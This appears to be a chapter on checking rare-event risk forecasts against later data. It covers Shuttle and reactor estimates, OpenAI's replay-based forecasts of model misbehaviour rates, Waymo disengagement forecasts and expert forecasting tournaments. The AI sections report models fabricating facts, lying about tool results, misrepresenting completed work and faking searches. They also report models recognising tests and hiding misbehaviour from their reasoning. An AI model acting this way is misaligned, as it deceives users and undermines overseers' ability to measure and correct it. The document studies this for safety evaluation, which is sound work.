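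The Space Shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or one loss in about 68 flights. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would be 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000.

Feynman collected the estimates when the engineers already knew of the Challenger loss, so the comparison is not quite fair. The 110 later flights, which included one loss (Columbia in 2003), are a better test. The probability of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, but only about 1 in 900 at the managers' rate. This is strong evidence against the managers' rate, but it does not show that the engineers' rate was accurate, because one loss would also be unsurprising at 1 in 50 or 1 in 300.

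### Why rare-event estimates seldom get a verdict

A rare-event estimate can be badly wrong for decades before anyone can tell. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the rate of core melts at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If the true rate were ten times that, or 1 in 2,000, an analyst would need about 7,000 reactor-years of data to have an 86% chance of rejecting the estimate at the 5% level. A hundred reactors would take 70 years to produce that much data. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 would take even longer. It would require 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years for the same hundred reactors.

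Systems also change during that time, sometimes because of the estimate itself. The Reactor Safety Study found that a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let fluid flow only one way, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one common type of reactor. According to Lewis and colleagues, the affected plants had dealt with this by 1978. The original estimate then no longer described those plants, and a good safety record afterwards could mean either that the estimate was too high or that the repair had worked.

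Wide error bands also make an estimate harder to refute. Few records will contradict an expert's range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The range may accurately describe what the expert knows, but an analyst would need many such ranges, on different systems, to tell whether they are too wide or too narrow.

Winkler and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters' 17,514 forecasts of the chance of rain or snow in Chicago were almost perfectly calibrated. The forecasters made the same kind of prediction repeatedly, had good data, soon learned whether they were right, and were rewarded for accuracy. Engineers who estimate repair times have some of these advantages, but those who estimate the risk of a core melt have almost none.

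None of these studies compares an elicited prior for a software failure rate with field data. The closest comparison involves tests of the reactor software LOCS, whose failure probability researchers also estimated from experts' scores. But the 10,000 demands in those tests were simulated, and the test results appeared before the estimate did. Field data from digital protection systems would not help much. The systems described earlier had no failures in 4,457 demands, which would not surprise an expert who expected one failure in 10,000 demands or one who expected one in a million.

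Software that fails more often would provide a better test. Experts would give a 90% range for the failure probability of each release, which could then be compared with the observed rate. With enough use to measure each rate well, accurate ranges would contain the observed rate for about 18 of 20 releases. If the experts were as overconfident as the average expert in the Australian study, their ranges would contain it for only about seven.

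## How predictions about AI systems have compared with later data

ChatGPT handles so many conversations that its developers can check a forecast of a failure rate within weeks, whereas reactor engineers would need decades. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then measured how often it did. The forecasts used only test data, not expert judgment.

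### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts with a random sample of real conversations with the previous model. The researchers cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, also a language model, checks each reply for misbehaviour. If it flags 25 replies in 100,000 for hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on a sample of the new model's real conversations. The old conversations serve as the operational profile, so the researchers don't have to divide use into categories and estimate their shares.

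The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not apply to these cases.

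Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but agreement between the predicted and observed rates does not show that either is right. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 30 acceptable replies per 100,000 both times. If the forecast of real failures is 5 per 100,000 and the true figure is 15, the researchers will see a predicted rate of 35 and an observed rate of 45. The forecast will appear to be off by a factor of about 1.3, although it was actually off by a factor of three.

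### Which forecasts came before the results

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were predictions in the usual sense, because the researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The study's main figures use the April forecasts.

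Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The second takes scores on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and converts them into rates using data from past releases. The second method covers only nine of the 20 categories.

The March forecasts did not significantly beat either method. The April forecasts appeared to do better, but the researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less accurate than they were. After the corrections, the simulation was no better than the old rates on average (p = 0.66). It still beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), though Williams and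 colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

### How close the forecasts were

Across the three releases and 20 categories, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or about 15. The table shows nine of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

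| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
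| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of these failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will have a high correlation. This makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

Among the behaviours in the table, the simulation improved most on the old rate when forecasting lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2. A company that relied on this forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

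When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that the Challenging Prompts also cover, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the prompts. Three of the prompts' six errors were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not show any change. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance.

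For GPT-5.4, simulated rates were closer to the later data than the old rates were in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated rates were closer in 8. OpenAI emphasises these categories because they matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Picking them afterwards also favours the simulation, because it leaves out every category in which the old rate was a good forecast.

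A fairer test for a decision-maker uses only the categories where the simulation predicted a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate in four of them, and the old rate was closer in the other four. A predicted large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to assume the change is real.

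### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In this replay, the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate, beyond chance, comes from the simulated environment. The difference in failure rate between this replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of changes in how people use the model.

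Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the live product, and have since fixed that software.

Developers can run part of this check before a release by replaying the current model's traffic. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This test measures the quality of the simulation, but it doesn't measure how a new model will change what people ask.

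Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the whole period of a model's use, and they now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

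Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another language model to generate the tools' responses. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated runs labeled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model generating the responses had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

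### Combining the simulation with the old rate

Williams and colleagues treated the old rate as a rival to the simulation, but it could also serve as a prior. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is their geometric mean, as in the earlier example of a developer's estimate and a company's record. For calculator hacking, this gives

√(11.0 × 1.7) = 4.3 per 100,000

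which is still far below 35.2 but much closer than 1.7. The next table applies the same formula to all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, using the study's published rates. The average errors are geometric means.

| Forecast | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rate | factor of 1.80 | factor of 5 |
| Simulation | factor of 1.75 | factor of 21 |
| Geometric mean of the two | factor of 1.74 | factor of 8 |

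Combining the forecasts limits the worst error but hardly changes the average error, because the old rate and the simulation were both too high or both too low in 16 of the 20 categories.

Another way to combine them is to take only the predicted change from the simulation, so that any constant bias cancels. In simulations, the rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Applying that increase to the real rate for GPT-5.2 gives

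17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31 per 100,000

compared with 25 from the simulation alone and 39 in use. In the nine categories for which the study gives the necessary figures, this reduces the average error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. But over all three releases it does no better than the simulation alone, with both at about 1.65. An analyst would need more releases to learn how much weight each source deserves.

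### Whether the models recognised the test

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models behaving better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

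GPT-5.2 reasoned in writing about how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

This advantage was smaller in a later simulation of coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. In 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap between real and simulated tasks.

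The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour would be about half as common with Astra as with Sol, with 34 flagged runs against 73. The reduction rose slightly, to 57%, when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed signs of suspecting a test. This is reassuring only if models that suspect a test write down their suspicion, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

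### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

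*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecasts and the real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat is mostly short conversations without tools. An outside auditor could use public data to tell whether a chatbot's failure rate is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but not to check a claim about an agent.

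### Rare failures and forecasts that nobody can check

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations. Showing that a failure is no more common than 1 in 10 million would take 30 million simulated replies without that failure, by the zero-failure bound. Even a simulation that large would not cover failures caused by a new feature, because it would reuse old conversations, which contain no requests that use the feature.

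Another difficulty is that a grader checks only for the failures on its list, so it can miss new kinds. Williams and colleagues therefore also used an automated audit to search the replies for unlisted misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it was only one failure, which was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

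Forecasts are useful only if developers keep the method fixed long enough to check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break the rules on harassment. In July, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, but its simulations showed no significant difference between the two models on harassment, so most of the gap probably comes from changes to the method. OpenAI acknowledged in July that such changes had made a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running the old method alongside the new one for one release.

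### Forecasting when drivers would take over

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) made earlier forecasts about Waymo's test cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They used 51 months of the company's reports to California, which recorded 528 disengagements, or occasions when a human driver took over. After each disengagement, they forecast how far the cars would go before the next.

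Researchers used reliability growth models, which software engineers developed for programs that improve as testers find and fix faults. Each model fits a trend to the distances between past failures and extends it to predict future ones. The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers recalibrated each model using its record of past predictions.

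Suppose a model forecasts a median of 10,000 miles to the next disengagement, but half of past disengagements came before the distance by which it had forecast a 30% chance of one, rather than 50%. The 30% point of the new forecast is then a better estimate of the median. With a constant failure rate, that point is at about 5,100 miles.

Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made the best-calibrated model's forecasts slightly too pessimistic. By the end of the data, most of the models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month, which means the individual distances used to score the forecasts were partly invented. They repeated the analysis with different random placements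 to see whether this mattered.

Zhao and colleagues recommend these forecasts for planning road tests but reject them as evidence of safety. The forecast that matters is the one for the latest version of the software, and it may be wrong even if the model predicted the last 500 disengagements well. If an update makes the cars ten times worse, the forecast can't reflect the change until the next failure. That would take about 750 miles for disengagements and, for fatal crashes at ten times the human rate, about 9 million miles on average.

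Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. As the software improves, drivers may trust it too much and fail to take over when they should, which would lower the count and make the cars less safe. Treating the count as a safety score would also give companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of accidents.

### Expert panels and forecasts of capability

Most of the panel forecasts about AI that have been checked against later data concerned capability, meaning what a system can do at its best, rather than how often it fails in use. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other subjects, about progress by 2025. Three questions concerned scores on standard benchmarks, and the fourth asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical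 Olympiad. Across the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The specialists gave an 8.6% probability to the gold-medal result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress. All four answers depended on that speed, so they are not independent. They are also weak evidence about failure rates, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still be more dangerous when it does fail. The specialists did better on these questions, which bears on a suggestion from the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, that good general forecasters could stand in for scarce specialists.

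Panels' estimates of harm from AI are harder to check than their estimates of capability or failure rates. Jackson and colleagues point out that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether attackers used AI. As more criminals adopt AI, researchers will also lose attacks made without AI as a basis for comparison.

Ordinary failure rates would be a much easier test. OpenAI's 20 kinds of misbehaviour would suit the trial suggested earlier, in which experts give a 90% range for each release's failure rate. For GPT-5.4, a simple range from a quarter to four times the old rate would have contained the observed rate in 18 of the 20 categories, so experts would add something only if they could be right as often with narrower ranges.
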